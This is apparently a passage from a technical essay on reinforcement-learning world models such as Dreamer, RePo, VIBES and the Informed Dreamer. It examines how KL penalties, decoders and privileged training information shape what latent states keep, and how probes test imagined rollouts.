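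*Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) calls the loss of small objects "object vanishing". On a task where an arm must reach a small target, the original Dreamer scored 8 out of 1,000 at 500,000 steps, and their version without a pixel decoder scored 868.

The memory makes the problem worse. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that Dreamer's decoder receives only the model's current state. If an earlier frame of the video helps predict the current one, the state has to carry information from that frame too.

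### RePo's objective

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, remove the pixel decoder and state directly what the latent should contain. It should have as much mutual information as possible with the rewards and little with the observations:

```
maximise      I( z ; rewards | actions )
subject to    I( z ; observations | actions )  <  ε
```

Neither quantity is computable in practice, so they replace each with a bound. A network that predicts the reward from the latent gives a lower bound on the information about rewards, up to a constant. The KL from encoder posterior to prior gives an upper bound on the information about observations:

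```
I( z ; rewards | actions )        ≥   E[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | zₜ) ]  +  constant
I( z ; observations | actions )   ≤   E[ Σₜ KL( q ‖ p ) ]
```

The upper bound has the same basis as Hoffman and Johnson's identity, so holding down the KL holds down the information.

A multiplier β then turns the constraint into a penalty:

```
E[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | zₜ) ]   −   β · ( E[ Σₜ KL( q ‖ p ) ]  −  ε )
```

The networks are trained to maximise this objective while a separate update raises β when the KL is above the target ε and lowers it when the KL is below. (Zhu and colleagues print a plus sign in front of β, which would push the KL above the target.) β starts at 0.0001 or 0.00001, so the penalty has almost no effect on the encoder early in training. The target is 3 nats for most tasks. PlaNet also uses 3 free nats but keeps the KL weight fixed, whereas RePo raises β until the KL falls to 3.

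The rest is an ordinary recurrent state-space model with KL balancing, and the policy learns from imagined sequences as in Dreamer. The encoder is now trained to record information only for predicting reward. Because the model is trained on whole sequences, this includes information that can help predict later rewards as well as the current one.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a scoreboard to the video behind the walking figure. It showed the reward collected so far, so an encoder could have encoded the score and left out the figure. They then trained a separate decoder on the learned latents, and its images showed the figure's joints but not the score. The agent scored 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it.

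### What the experiments found

The main test used six simulated control tasks with greyscale video clips as backgrounds. The baselines were

- Dreamer;
- TIA and Denoised MDP, which model the distractions separately from the task;
- TD-MPC, which plans with a latent model trained to predict value;
- DeepMDP and DBC, which learn a representation but no simulator to plan in.

RePo learned faster than all of them and reached higher final scores on all six tasks. On the same tasks with plain backgrounds, it matched Dreamer's final scores but took longer to reach them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the slower learning to rewards being a sparser signal than pixels.

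The researchers also tested both methods on a real robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none. The gap is large, but the exact percentage is imprecise because each method had only two training runs.

In the ablations on the walking task, the results depend heavily on the target ε. If ε is too small, the latent loses information needed to predict rewards. If ε is too large, the dynamics model becomes inaccurate and the policy suffers. If the multiplier β adjusts quickly, it enforces the constraint before the agent has explored much, and the agent then explores badly.

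The filter also works only on the kinds of images it was trained on. When Zhu and colleagues trained RePo on plain backgrounds and then switched to video backgrounds, they had to retrain the image encoder. They used ten recordings that paired the same states in both settings, and performance nearly recovered within 50,000 steps.

### Unpredictable, irrelevant and unobserved

Zhu and colleagues justify the KL as a filter by saying that distractions are unpredictable. That is true of random videos, but wallpaper is a distraction too, and nothing is easier to predict. Three properties need separating here:

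- A fact is *unpredictable* if the prior cannot anticipate it from the memory.
- It is *irrelevant* if knowing it doesn't improve the prediction of any reward, now or later.
- It is *unobserved* if no sensor reading shows it.

The KL term penalizes a fact only for being unpredictable. Irrelevance matters in RePo because the researchers removed the decoder, so encoding an irrelevant fact does not lower the rest of the loss. The model reliably discards facts that are both unpredictable and irrelevant.

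Suppose a cleaning robot works in the museum at night, and its reward is the area of floor it cleans.

| Fact | Can the memory predict it? | Does it affect the reward? | Does the camera show it? | What RePo's objective favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture on the lobby television | no | no | yes | discarding it |
| The colour of the walls | yes, after the first image | no | yes | almost nothing either way |
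| A spill on the floor | no | yes | yes | recording it, if the effect is large enough |
| An empty diamond case | no | no | yes | discarding it |
| A thief's faked camera feed | no | no | no | nothing either way |

The walls are a distraction, but the KL term barely penalizes recording them. Recording which of 90 rooms the robot is in adds ln 90, or 4.5 nats, once. After that the memory predicts the room, so the average over a 100-step episode is 0.045 nats per step. Recording a single binary detail of the television picture that changes at random adds 0.69 nats at every step.

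The empty case is the most worrying row because it is the most important fact in the building and the camera shows it clearly. Recording it adds an average of 0.199 nats of KL per night, as calculated earlier, but does not improve the prediction of floor area. The objective therefore favours an encoder that discards this information whenever β is above zero. Training with a pixel decoder, despite its faults, gives some reward for keeping the information if the case is large enough in the image.

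Making the reward depend on the fact may not be enough for the model to keep it. Suppose the museum deducts one point on nights with an empty case, and the reward predictor assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1. Knowing about the case then improves reward prediction by 0.05 × 0.95 / 2 = 0.024 nats on average, about an eighth of the KL. At a KL weight of 1, the objective still favours leaving it out. The model therefore tends to leave out rare events unless the reward attached to them is large.

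As in the one-step museum, the penalty doesn't make the model discard a guess that the feed may be faked. But RePo removes one reason to have that guess. If an inspector arrives in the morning, Dreamer has to predict the image of the report, and a good estimate of the risk of theft helps it do so. RePo has to predict the report only if some reward depends on it.

A fourth property, *uncontrollable*, is often confused with these. Zhu and colleagues write that an agent should neglect what it cannot influence. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the latent into a part the agent controls and a part it doesn't, assumes that distractions fall in the uncontrolled part, and uses only the controlled part to act. But many things an agent can't control still matter. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods fail on a reaching task with a randomly placed goal because the arm's movements never affect the goal,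 so the latent tends to underrepresent it, even though the goal determines the reward.

Zhu et al. and Freed et al. both acknowledge that a model built this way is specific to the reward it was trained on. If the museum later wants the cleaning robot to also work as a guard, the model has to learn about the display case from scratch.

### Decoder-free models that keep the KL

Other researchers have dropped the pixel decoder without relying on reward as the only training signal. *Dreaming* keeps the KL term and replaces the decoder with a classifier that has to match each latent to its own image among many others.

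| Task | Dreamer with pixel decoder | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 698 | 925 |
| Reaching a small target | 8 | 868 |
| Inserting a connector | 169 | 629 |
| Walking | 955 | 469 |
| Running | 781 | 566 |

The last two rows show that a background can matter. In those tasks the camera follows the robot, so the floor sliding past shows the robot's speed. Okada and Taniguchi suggest that the classifier could tell images apart by the robot's pose alone, without using the floor. The good scores also depend on randomly cropping the training images, not only on removing the decoder. Without cropping, the score for reaching a small target fell from 868 to 11.

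Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) don't use cropping in *R2-Dreamer*. They train the model to map the latent to a compact code of the current image, matching it feature by feature while keeping different features uncorrelated. They keep DreamerV3's KL terms and weights. The model did much better than DreamerV3 on tasks where they shrank the important objects to a few pixels. They haven't tested it with moving backgrounds.

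They also trained a Dreamer model with no visual objective, using only reward prediction, episode-end prediction and the KL term. This is close to RePo's method, but it performed poorly on 20 tasks with plain backgrounds. RePo had matched Dreamer on the plain-background tasks it was tested on. RePo's multiplier, which starts near zero and has a target tuned to each environment, may explain the difference, but this is a guess because the two teams also built on different versions of Dreamer.

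*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. They let agents explore without task rewards, using 24 measures of what is worth exploring, and then tested how useful the resulting world models were for real tasks. They tried each measure with three kinds of model: DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, and NE-Dreamer, which predicts the code of the next image instead of matching the current one. DreamerV3, which has a pixel decoder, was generally the strongest, especially in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools. R2-Dreamer did well when the agent received joint positions instead of images.

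This result suggests that a decoder can help when the future task is unknown, because reconstruction keeps details that no current reward requires, and some of them turn out to be useful. All three models use DreamerV3's KL terms unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the KL. It doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder either, because the replacement losses differ in scale and in the networks they need, which changes the KL's weight relative to the other losses. Keller and colleagues describe it as a comparison of whole strategies.

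### Models without a KL term

TD-MPC drops the decoder and the KL term, and trains its encoder and latent dynamics to predict value, the total reward expected from a state onwards. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it did worse than RePo when videos played in the background. They attribute this to the lack of any pressure to keep its latents minimal. They may be right, but TD-MPC also plans actions differently and has a different prediction target, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

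Another family predicts the next embedding, meaning the encoder's output for the next image, and compares the prediction with the real one by squared error. This is less of a departure from the KL than it appears. For two Gaussians with the same fixed variance σ²,

```
KL  =  ( squared distance between their means )  /  2σ²
```

so a squared-error loss between embeddings also penalises whatever the model failed to predict. What has gone is the noise. An encoder that adds no noise can shrink every embedding towards a single point, and the prediction error shrinks with it. At the extreme, all images get the same embedding, and prediction is perfect and useless. The KL has this solution too, as posterior collapse. In every one of these models, something else has to prevent it.

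Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, list several ways to prevent representation collapse. DINO-WM uses a pretrained encoder and never updates it. PLDM penalises embeddings that vary too little or whose features are correlated. LeWorldModel pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian. V-JEPA 2 takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Their own model is trained to predict the agent's action from the embeddings before and after it.

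The choice of guard affects which information the embeddings keep. In one test, the agent moves one dot on a white canvas while another dot wanders at random. The trained embeddings varied along only as many directions as the agent could control, so they did not encode the wandering dot. The same would apply to a person walking through the room, whom the agent also can't control. A frozen encoder, by contrast, keeps whatever it learned to encode in earlier training, including distractions.

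### How much the KL itself contributes

The KL term in RePo both trains the prior and restrains the encoder, so deleting it would not be a fair test of its filtering. A better test would vary only the restraint on the encoder, and RePo's ablation of KL balancing comes close to this. Giving more weight to the prior's training helped at first, but when too little weight remained on the encoder's restraint, the posterior began to encode irrelevant information. This is direct evidence, though from a single task, that the penalty does some of the filtering.

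VIBES, a model by Freed and colleagues, provides a second test. Its encoder adds a fixed amount of noise to a vector of fixed length, which limits how much information the latent can carry. Because the noise is fixed, training the dynamics model and encoder to make latents predictable is the same as reducing the KL, up to a constant. The simplest version of VIBES predicts only rewards and its own latents, so it resembles RePo with a constant KL weight.

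The full version adds a second predictor, the adversary, which is given the entire history of images. The loss depends on how much better the adversary predicts the next latent than the dynamics model does. Both predict a random event equally badly, so its effect cancels out and the loss doesn't penalise a latent merely for being unpredictable.

| Model | Moving video, average of six tasks | Still scenes, lifting a cube | Still scenes, turning a tap |
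|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, 10.5 million parameters | 277 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES with a pixel decoder instead of the adversary | 417 | not tested | not tested |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 509 | 365 |
| VIBES | 701 | 562 | 757 |
| RePo | not tested | 83 | 92 |

In the first column, the second and third rows differ in little besides the pixel decoder. Removing it raised the average by 189 points, with the limit on capacity unchanged. Walking was again an exception, scoring 639 with the decoder and 556 without. The fourth row also removes the penalty on surprise as such, and the score rose by another 95 points. So an agent can ignore a background video without being penalised for unpredictability, as long as its latent has limited capacity and no decoder competes for that capacity. Freed and colleagues attribute the filtering to the noisy, fixed-size latent, although their theory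 doesn't cover that part.

DreamerV3 did best on the still scenes, which are indoor photographs that change only between episodes, although its lead over VIBES was within the noise. This fits the calculation for the museum walls, because a still background enters the latent once and the memory then retains it. It fits less well with Zhu and colleagues' own results, in which RePo beat Dreamer on similar scenes. RePo's scores in the table come from an earlier paper by another team, and RePo's model is about a sixth the size of this DreamerV3. Size clearly matters, since a DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored only 105 on the tap task.

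Freed and colleagues also measured how often a latent's nearest neighbours came from the same room. The share was about 41% for DreamerV3 and 6 to 8% for VIBES, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The larger Dreamer still turned the tap, even though it had kept a good deal of information about the room.

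## Observed and imagined states: what probes find in each

Freed and colleagues found room identity in latent states that Dreamer's encoder had computed from real images. But Dreamer's policy learns from imagined states, which can lack information that the observed states contain. The KL term compares the two kinds of state only one step at a time, and only on average.

### A small average and a long rollout

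Suppose a parked lorry appears in 2% of a driving model's training steps. While the lorry is in view, the encoder records it with certainty at every step. The prior gives a probability of 0.8 that the lorry will still be there at the next step and 0.2 that the road will be empty. Once the lorry disappears from an imagined sequence, it doesn't come back.

```
KL on a step with the lorry:                  ln(1 / 0.8)    =  0.223 nats
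average over all steps:                       0.02 · 0.223   =  0.0045 nats
lorry still present after 15 imagined steps:  0.8^15         =  0.035
```

The average KL is tiny, yet the lorry disappears from 96% of 15-step rollouts. Raising the 0.8 to 1 would lower the loss by less than half a hundredth of a nat, so a network with limited capacity will usually gain more by improving something else. During training the encoder also puts the lorry back at every step, so the 15-step error never enters the loss. (DreamerV3's one-nat floor can make this worse on steps where little else is new.)

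*Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) shows a similar failure in DreamerV2. After 15 real frames, the model imagined the next 35, and by the end an object had changed colour.

A standard bound describes how such errors build up. Suppose that each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and that the learned transition multiplies the distance between any two latents by at most L. As *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves in a few lines, the error after K steps is then at most

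```
ε · ( 1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1) )

K = 15:    L = 0.8  →  4.8 ε       L = 1  →  15 ε       L = 1.2  →  72 ε
```

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three cases, in which the error stays controlled, grows linearly or grows geometrically. The bound needs an ε that holds at every step of the rollout. A small average KL doesn't guarantee this, because the steps with the lorry can be far worse than the rest. A small L also has a drawback. At L = 0.8, the latents for "lorry ahead" and "clear road" also move closer together under the same actions, and after 15 steps the distance between them is at most 3.5% of what it was.

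Prediction error can grow over time even when the model is accurate, because the system is random. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, fitted a model to a process in which each value is 0.9 times the last one plus random noise. The fitted coefficient was 0.9001. The squared error was 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after 16, and the true coefficient gave the same 5.10, because the noise accumulates. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, likewise found that the system's dynamics have the most influence on the size and shape of the error. A difference between imagined and observed states is therefore a fault in the model only to the extent that the future was predictable.

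Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used tasks in which the state and actions fully determined the future. They compared the latents a model imagined with those it inferred from real observations under the same actions. When DreamerV3 received true positions and velocities on the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, its imagined latents explained 95.2% of the variance after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30. With camera images as input, they explained only 63.8% after 10 steps.

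Supplying the true velocities alongside the images didn't help DreamerV3, and its 10-step figure fell to 37.9%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the velocity reached the posterior but not the prior, which may have created a mismatch between the two. They also found that Dreamer's controller can earn high rewards even when its imagined latents are inaccurate, so good performance doesn't rule out this problem.

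### An obstacle that fades in imagination

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loss in the driving simulator CARLA. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, their workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a single-seed case study, meaning they trained the world model only once.

The model is a recurrent state-space model with a memory of 256 numbers and a Gaussian latent of 64, trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving. Its planner imagines 500 action sequences at a time, 12 to 15 steps ahead, and favours those whose latents resemble expert driving. As a probe, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network alongside the world model to predict from the memory and latent whether there was an obstacle.

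They then collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They applied the probe to the observed state when the car met the obstacle. The model imagined 15 more steps from that state, using the agent's planned actions, and they applied the same probe at each one. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random obstacle state gets a higher probe score than a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. The separation is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in log-odds.

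| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

With 100 sequences of each kind, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.03 to 0.04 if the sequences are independent. The overall fall is too large to be explained by this sampling noise, but a second training run could still give a different curve.

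Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the planner's uncertainty estimate gave any warning when obstacles faded. The estimate is the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent, a common measure of how unfamiliar a situation is to a model. Used as an obstacle detector, the disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, which is about chance. An obstacle can fade only from rollouts that started with one, so a measure that responded to the loss should have differed between those rollouts and the rest.

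### Whether the transition model is the bottleneck

In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues argue that the transition model alone causes the decay, since the probe is the same throughout. But they trained the probe only on observed states. If the prior encodes an obstacle slightly differently from the encoder, the imagined state could still contain information about the obstacle that the probe misses.

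They acknowledge this later in the paper but discount it for two reasons. First, a fixed offset between observed and imagined states would lower the AUC only once, whereas the measured AUC keeps falling. Second, the AUC falls most sharply at the first step, which they take as a sign that the transition model loses information at every step.

The first reason rules out only a fixed offset. The mismatch would also grow with depth if imagined states drifted further from the probe's training data at each step. The second reason fits the rival explanation at least as well, because the first step, where the latent starts coming from the prior instead of the encoder, accounts for 1.30 of the 2.78 lost in separation (47%). The 57% loss in separation is weaker evidence than the AUC, because halving every probe score would halve the separation without changing the order of any two states.

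The comparison also lacks an observed AUC for later steps. The observed AUC of 0.85 is for the moment when the car meets the obstacle. Fifteen steps later, an accurate forecast might show the obstacle filling the windscreen or already behind the car. The right comparison for step 15 is the encoder's state after 15 real steps with the same actions, which could have an AUC above or below 0.85.

Training a new probe on imagined states at each depth would help separate the explanations. If it reached 0.85 at step 15, the imagined states still contained the information and the old probe had failed to read it. If it stayed near 0.71 while the observed states at the same step gave 0.85, the transition model would be the likely cause. Kwon and colleagues propose this as the next test, but they had no obstacle labels for the imagined states. Running the imagined actions in the simulator would provide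 them.

The car avoided 28 of 28 obstacles when the system received their coordinates, and none when it didn't. This doesn't settle the matter, because in the second condition Kwon and colleagues removed six aids at once, including ready-made steering movements. The car may have lacked a way to swerve, as well as any indication that it should.

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) makes a better-matched comparison, though in a different kind of model. It tests two models that predict the consequences of candidate actions. A linear probe for the outcome did as well on the imagined future as on the real one, within a margin of 0.15 set in advance. The signal was weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.16 in one model, but the result suggests that imagined states can retain the information that observation provides.

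### Rollouts that drift towards the familiar

*Biased Dreams* compares imagined rollouts directly with the simulator. Its models were recurrent state-space models trained on four control tasks, such as making a simulated figure run, with five seeds per task and both Gaussian and categorical latents. An added decoder turned each latent into body positions. After the model imagined a rollout, the simulator executed the same actions from the same start, and the error was the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

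They also trained a separate ensemble of five networks to predict the next state. For each task and seed, they used rollouts from 1,000 random states to pick the ten states on which the ensemble agreed most (familiar) and the ten on which it agreed least (unfamiliar). They then started ten imagined 50-step rollouts from each of these states. The pattern was similar for both kinds of latent.

| Starting state | Ensemble disagreement | Error in body positions |
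|---|---|---|
| Familiar | low throughout | grows |
| Unfamiliar | high at first, then falls to the familiar level | grows |

The proposed explanation is an *attractor* effect, in which imagined rollouts move towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well, whether or not the real body would go there. The researchers projected the latents onto two dimensions and plotted the average direction of movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of ordinary behaviour. On a similar task, by contrast, the predictions of an ensemble model that works on joint positions instead of images became unstable, and disagreement among its members stayed high. The plots show selected rollouts from the best run on each task, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative.

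Disagreement would miss an error like the vanished lorry. Once the lorry has vanished, the imagined car is on an empty road, and the training data are full of empty roads, so all five networks make similar predictions about what happens next. The road should not be empty, but none of the networks checks that. Adding up the disagreement along the whole rollout would help only if the networks had disagreed at the step where the lorry vanished. Networks trained on the same data can all get a rare event wrong in the same way, which is how Kwon and colleagues interpret their chance-level result.

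Part of the fall in disagreement after unfamiliar starts is probably a selection effect. The researchers picked those states because their disagreement was extremely high, so later values would tend to be lower anyway. For familiar starts, selection would make later disagreement rise. Disagreement instead stayed low while the error grew, so the familiar starts are the stronger half of the result.

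The imagined rollouts also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, although one-step predictions from observed states were accurate. *Biased Dreams* links this to the attractor, because a trained agent spends much of its time in high-reward states and those become the familiar ones. The replay method may be a simpler contributing cause. The policy chose each action for the imagined body, and the simulator replayed those actions without letting the policy react. A running figure would soon stumble this way even if the model's errors were small and not biased towards familiar states.

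### Decodable facts

A good probe score on held-out data shows that a fact is *decodable*, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it from the states tested. The score needs a baseline. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) tests whether recurrent models remember the layout of a maze, and in the smaller maze a constant guess about the walls is right 80.8% of the time. A second baseline gives the probe only the current image, to measure how much the memory adds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare their probes with one trained on shuffled labels. They also keep whole episodes together when they split the data, so that almost identical frames don't end up in both the training and test sets.

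Researchers should also freeze the world model before training the probe if they want to know what its ordinary objective made it encode. The CARLA probe was part of the world model's training. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports that adding a probe's loss to a world model's objective makes the probed features easier to decode. The AUC of 0.85 might therefore have been lower if the model had trained on reconstruction and KL alone, without obstacle labels.

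Being able to decode a variable from observed states also does not show that it can be decoded from imagined ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this using a perfect simulator in place of a learned model, adding noise to its transitions without changing the encoding. Probes on the observed states stayed perfect, while the rollouts became inaccurate and the reward fell.

### Facts that the model uses

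A probe can find information in a model that plays no part in what the model does. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a model on a block-pushing task. The versions' probe scores differed by at most 0.03, but planning succeeded in 49.3% of attempts with the worst version and 92.7% with the best. The planner ranked plans by the distance between latents, which in the worst version was a poor measure of real progress.

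To show that a model uses a fact, researchers have to change that fact inside the model and check whether the right consequences follow. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this in a recurrent model of two colliding objects. They edited the hidden state once to change one object's velocity, then let the model run for 12 steps. The imagined path had to match the simulator's path for the new velocity, and quantities that the change should not affect had to stay the same. The result also had to differ from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Velocity edits passed these tests, but edits to an object's position did not.

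The effect of an edit has to be measured by something other than the probe's own score. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a probe on the memory of a small DreamerV3 to detect when the KL was high. The probe tracked something like a running count of recent surprises, which explained 80% of the variation in its score on one task and 26% on another. On a test where the current KL was matched, the probe had an AUC of 0.72 and ensemble disagreement had 0.55, so the memory can contain a warning that disagreement misses.

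Aadithiyan then removed the probe's direction from the memory. The probe's score dropped sharply, which Aadithiyan offers as evidence that the model uses the signal. The model's next-step prediction error is a better measure, because removing the direction a probe reads is bound to change the probe's score. That error didn't clearly change in any of five training runs. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* provides better evidence that Dreamer uses its memory, reporting that small subnetworks are enough to store memories and act on them.

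A claim that a model uses the information a probe finds should also specify which behaviour that information affects. In an experiment on written reasoning, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), replacing a model's internal state with another made the model mention the other state's candidate answer next in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was replaced.

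### Calibrated beliefs

The strongest claim is that the model represents a fact as a calibrated belief, so that a 5% probability inside the model corresponds to a 5% frequency in the world. An AUC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Checking the probe's probabilities against real frequencies isn't enough either, as the museum example shows.

Suppose the latent only copies the camera's picture, and researchers train a probe on it using the true record of thefts. On nights when the picture shows the diamond, the probe learns to give theft a probability of 5.3%. That is exactly right, but the number came from the labels. The model could have learned from pictures alone and contain nothing about thieves. (The trained reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* raises the same doubt.)

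A better test uses the model's own predictions. If the training data include the morning inspections, researchers can start from a night when the picture shows the diamond and let the model imagine the next morning many times. If the model's belief is right, the inspector should report a theft on about 6.2% of those mornings. If the researchers add another clue, such as a broken window, the figure should change as Bayes' rule requires. If they edit the state until the probe gives theft a probability of 50%, the inspector should report a theft on about half of the imagined mornings. Researchers have reason to think that the probe and the model's predictions depend on the same quantity only if the model passes these checks. The rollouts should be only a step or two long, since longer ones would mix errors in the belief with errors that build up in imagination.

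No such test exists for a theft that nobody ever discovers, because the pictures don't determine the model's prior probability of a faked feed. A probe trained on the true record could output the right frequency whatever that prior was.

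## Informed Dreamer: training on facts the agent will not see

Training a probe on the true record of thefts does not change the world model. To make the model's states hold the information needed to predict the record, we can add the record to the model's own training targets. *Informed POMDP* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2023) does this with DreamerV3 and calls the result the Informed Dreamer.

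The extra information is available only during training. A simulator has the exact position of every object, even if the agent gets only a blurred camera image. Real machines can also have extra sensors during training. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car maker that fits a small training fleet with lidar, an expensive laser sensor, and sells cars that have only cameras.

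Lambrechts and colleagues write i for the training information, and require that the observation x depends on the world's state only through i. This is easy to arrange, because i can simply be the observation plus whatever else is available. The objective then changes in one place:

```
Dreamer:            E_q[ log p(reward | h, z) + log p(x | h, z) ]  −  KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

Informed Dreamer:   E_q[ log p(reward | h, z) + log p(i | h, z) ]  −  KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )
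```

The decoder now predicts i instead of x. The encoder still receives only the ordinary observation, so the trained agent can run without the extra information.

### A theft record as a target

Suppose the museum's camera takes only one picture, at the start of the night. The training data also contain a true record of whether the diamond is gone at each step. The table assumes that the decoder predicts the picture and the record separately, and that the KL term has full weight and no floor.

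| What the state keeps | KL, once | Loss on the picture, once | Loss on the theft record, at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.199 | 0.325 |
| The picture | 0.199 | 0 | 0.196 |

Without the last column, the two models tie, as they did in the one-step museum. With the record included, the model that keeps the picture does better by 0.129 nats, which is the mutual information between the picture and the theft. It gains this much at every step, because the memory never receives the record and the model has to predict it afresh each time. Over a training sequence of 64 steps, keeping the picture saves about 8.3 nats and adds 0.199 nats of KL. An ordinary Dreamer could forget the picture once the camera went dark without increasing its loss.

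Predicting the record also trains the model to give the right probability of a faked feed after it sees the diamond. With only the pictures to predict, a model in the one-step museum could put that probability at 53% and have no higher loss than with the correct 5.3%. When the decoder predicts the record, its average loss on the record for nights when the model sees the diamond is 0.742 nats at 53% and 0.206 nats at 5.3%.

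The encoder never sees the hidden fact, so the KL can only penalize recording the evidence for it. For a single prediction with the KL at full weight, recording the evidence never reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the KL, because the latent can't contain more information about the theft than about the picture. Here the loss falls by 0.129 and the KL rises by 0.199. A clue that only helps predict one hidden fact once is therefore not worth recording at full weight. It becomes worth recording if the fact must be predicted repeatedly, or if the weight is as low as DreamerV3's 0.1.

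In this example, the model's 5.3% belief about the thief appears in the decoder's prediction of the record, not in the encoder posterior, which puts all its probability on what the picture showed. An encoder that sampled a guess about the thief would have a higher loss, as in the morning inspector case.

Even that depends on the decoder. Dreamer-type decoders usually assume Gaussian noise of fixed variance, so they learn only the average. For a yes-or-no fact coded as 1 or 0, the average is the probability of a yes. For a ball that is either on the far left or the far right, the average is somewhere in between, where the ball never is.

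### What the sufficiency theorem guarantees

Lambrechts and colleagues also prove that a good enough solution to this prediction problem supports the best possible behaviour. The theorem is about a summary of the history, such as the memory. It has two conditions:

- The agent can update the summary from its old value, the latest action and the new observation, without going back over the history.
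- The summary predicts the next reward and the next training information, for any action, as well as the full history does.

If both hold, the best policy that uses only the summary gets as much reward as the best policy that uses the whole history. This follows because the observation depends on the world only through i, so a summary that gives the right distribution over the next i also gives the right distribution over the next observation. An earlier theorem by Subramanian and colleagues covers that case.

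When i is the full state, the second condition comes close to requiring a belief, because the summary must give the correct probability of every possible next state. These probabilities are the belief moved forward by one step.

The guarantee assumes that training data can contain any history and action, that the networks are flexible enough, and that training finds the optimum of the true log-probability. The Informed Dreamer instead maximises a bound, using sampled latents, KL balancing and free bits, and the theorem doesn't cover any of these.

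It also doesn't show that the extra information helps. By the earlier theorem, predicting ordinary observations and rewards is already sufficient for optimal behaviour. Lambrechts and colleagues expect learning to be faster because i contains at least as much information about the state as x does, but they say this still lacks a formal justification. The new condition is stricter than optimal behaviour requires. If a theft never affects a reward or an observation, an optimal agent can ignore it, but a summary that predicts the theft record can't. That extra information is the reason to use the condition if the goal is to inspect the model.

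### Where learning sped up and where it didn't

The experiments use DreamerV3's published code with the same settings for both agents, and average five training runs for each.

| Tasks | What the agent observes | Training information | Informed Dreamer's final return is higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying Mountain Hike | its position or altitude, with noise | exact position and orientation | 3 of 4 |
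| Velocity Control | speeds of a robot's joints | joint positions as well | 13 of 18 |
| Pop Gym | parts of memory games, board games and control problems | the full state | 7 of 10 |
| Flickering Atari | the game screen, blank half the time | selected variables from the game's memory | 6 of 12 |
| Flickering Control | images of a robot, blank half the time | the full state | 2 of 18 |

That adds up to 31 of 62 tasks, and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The Informed Dreamer learned faster in all four hiking tasks, where the agent never observes which way it is facing, and in nearly all the Velocity Control tasks. It did badly in Flickering Control, where the neighbouring frames show most of what a blank screen hides. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the extra information was of no use there and hard to predict.

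The largest gains came in Repeat Previous, a Pop Gym task. The agent observes a stream of random symbols and earns reward for repeating the one it saw k steps earlier. The training information contains the last k observations.

| Delay k | Dreamer | Informed Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| 32 | −0.41 | 0.46 |
| 64 | −0.36 | 0.33 |

At delays of 32 and 64, ordinary Dreamer didn't improve during training. This is a little surprising, because the reward depends on the old symbol, so ordinary Dreamer also had a target that remembering would help it predict. My best guess, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the informed decoder provides a denser training signal, because it has to produce every recent symbol at every step, including the easy ones from one or two steps back, and this lets training lengthen the memory gradually.

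Another test varied the quality of the training information in a hiking task. The more accurate the position and orientation were, the faster the agent learned. When the position was no better than the ordinary observation and the orientation was pure noise, the Informed Dreamer did worse than Dreamer. In theory, a pure-noise target leaves the best representation unchanged because no state can predict it, but in practice it interfered with learning.

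In the suites with images, replacing x with i adds hidden facts to the target but also removes the pixels, and pixel reconstruction has problems with small objects. An improvement in Flickering Pong could therefore come from either change. The comparisons also measure only returns, which are weak evidence of whether the decoder's probabilities for hidden facts are correct.

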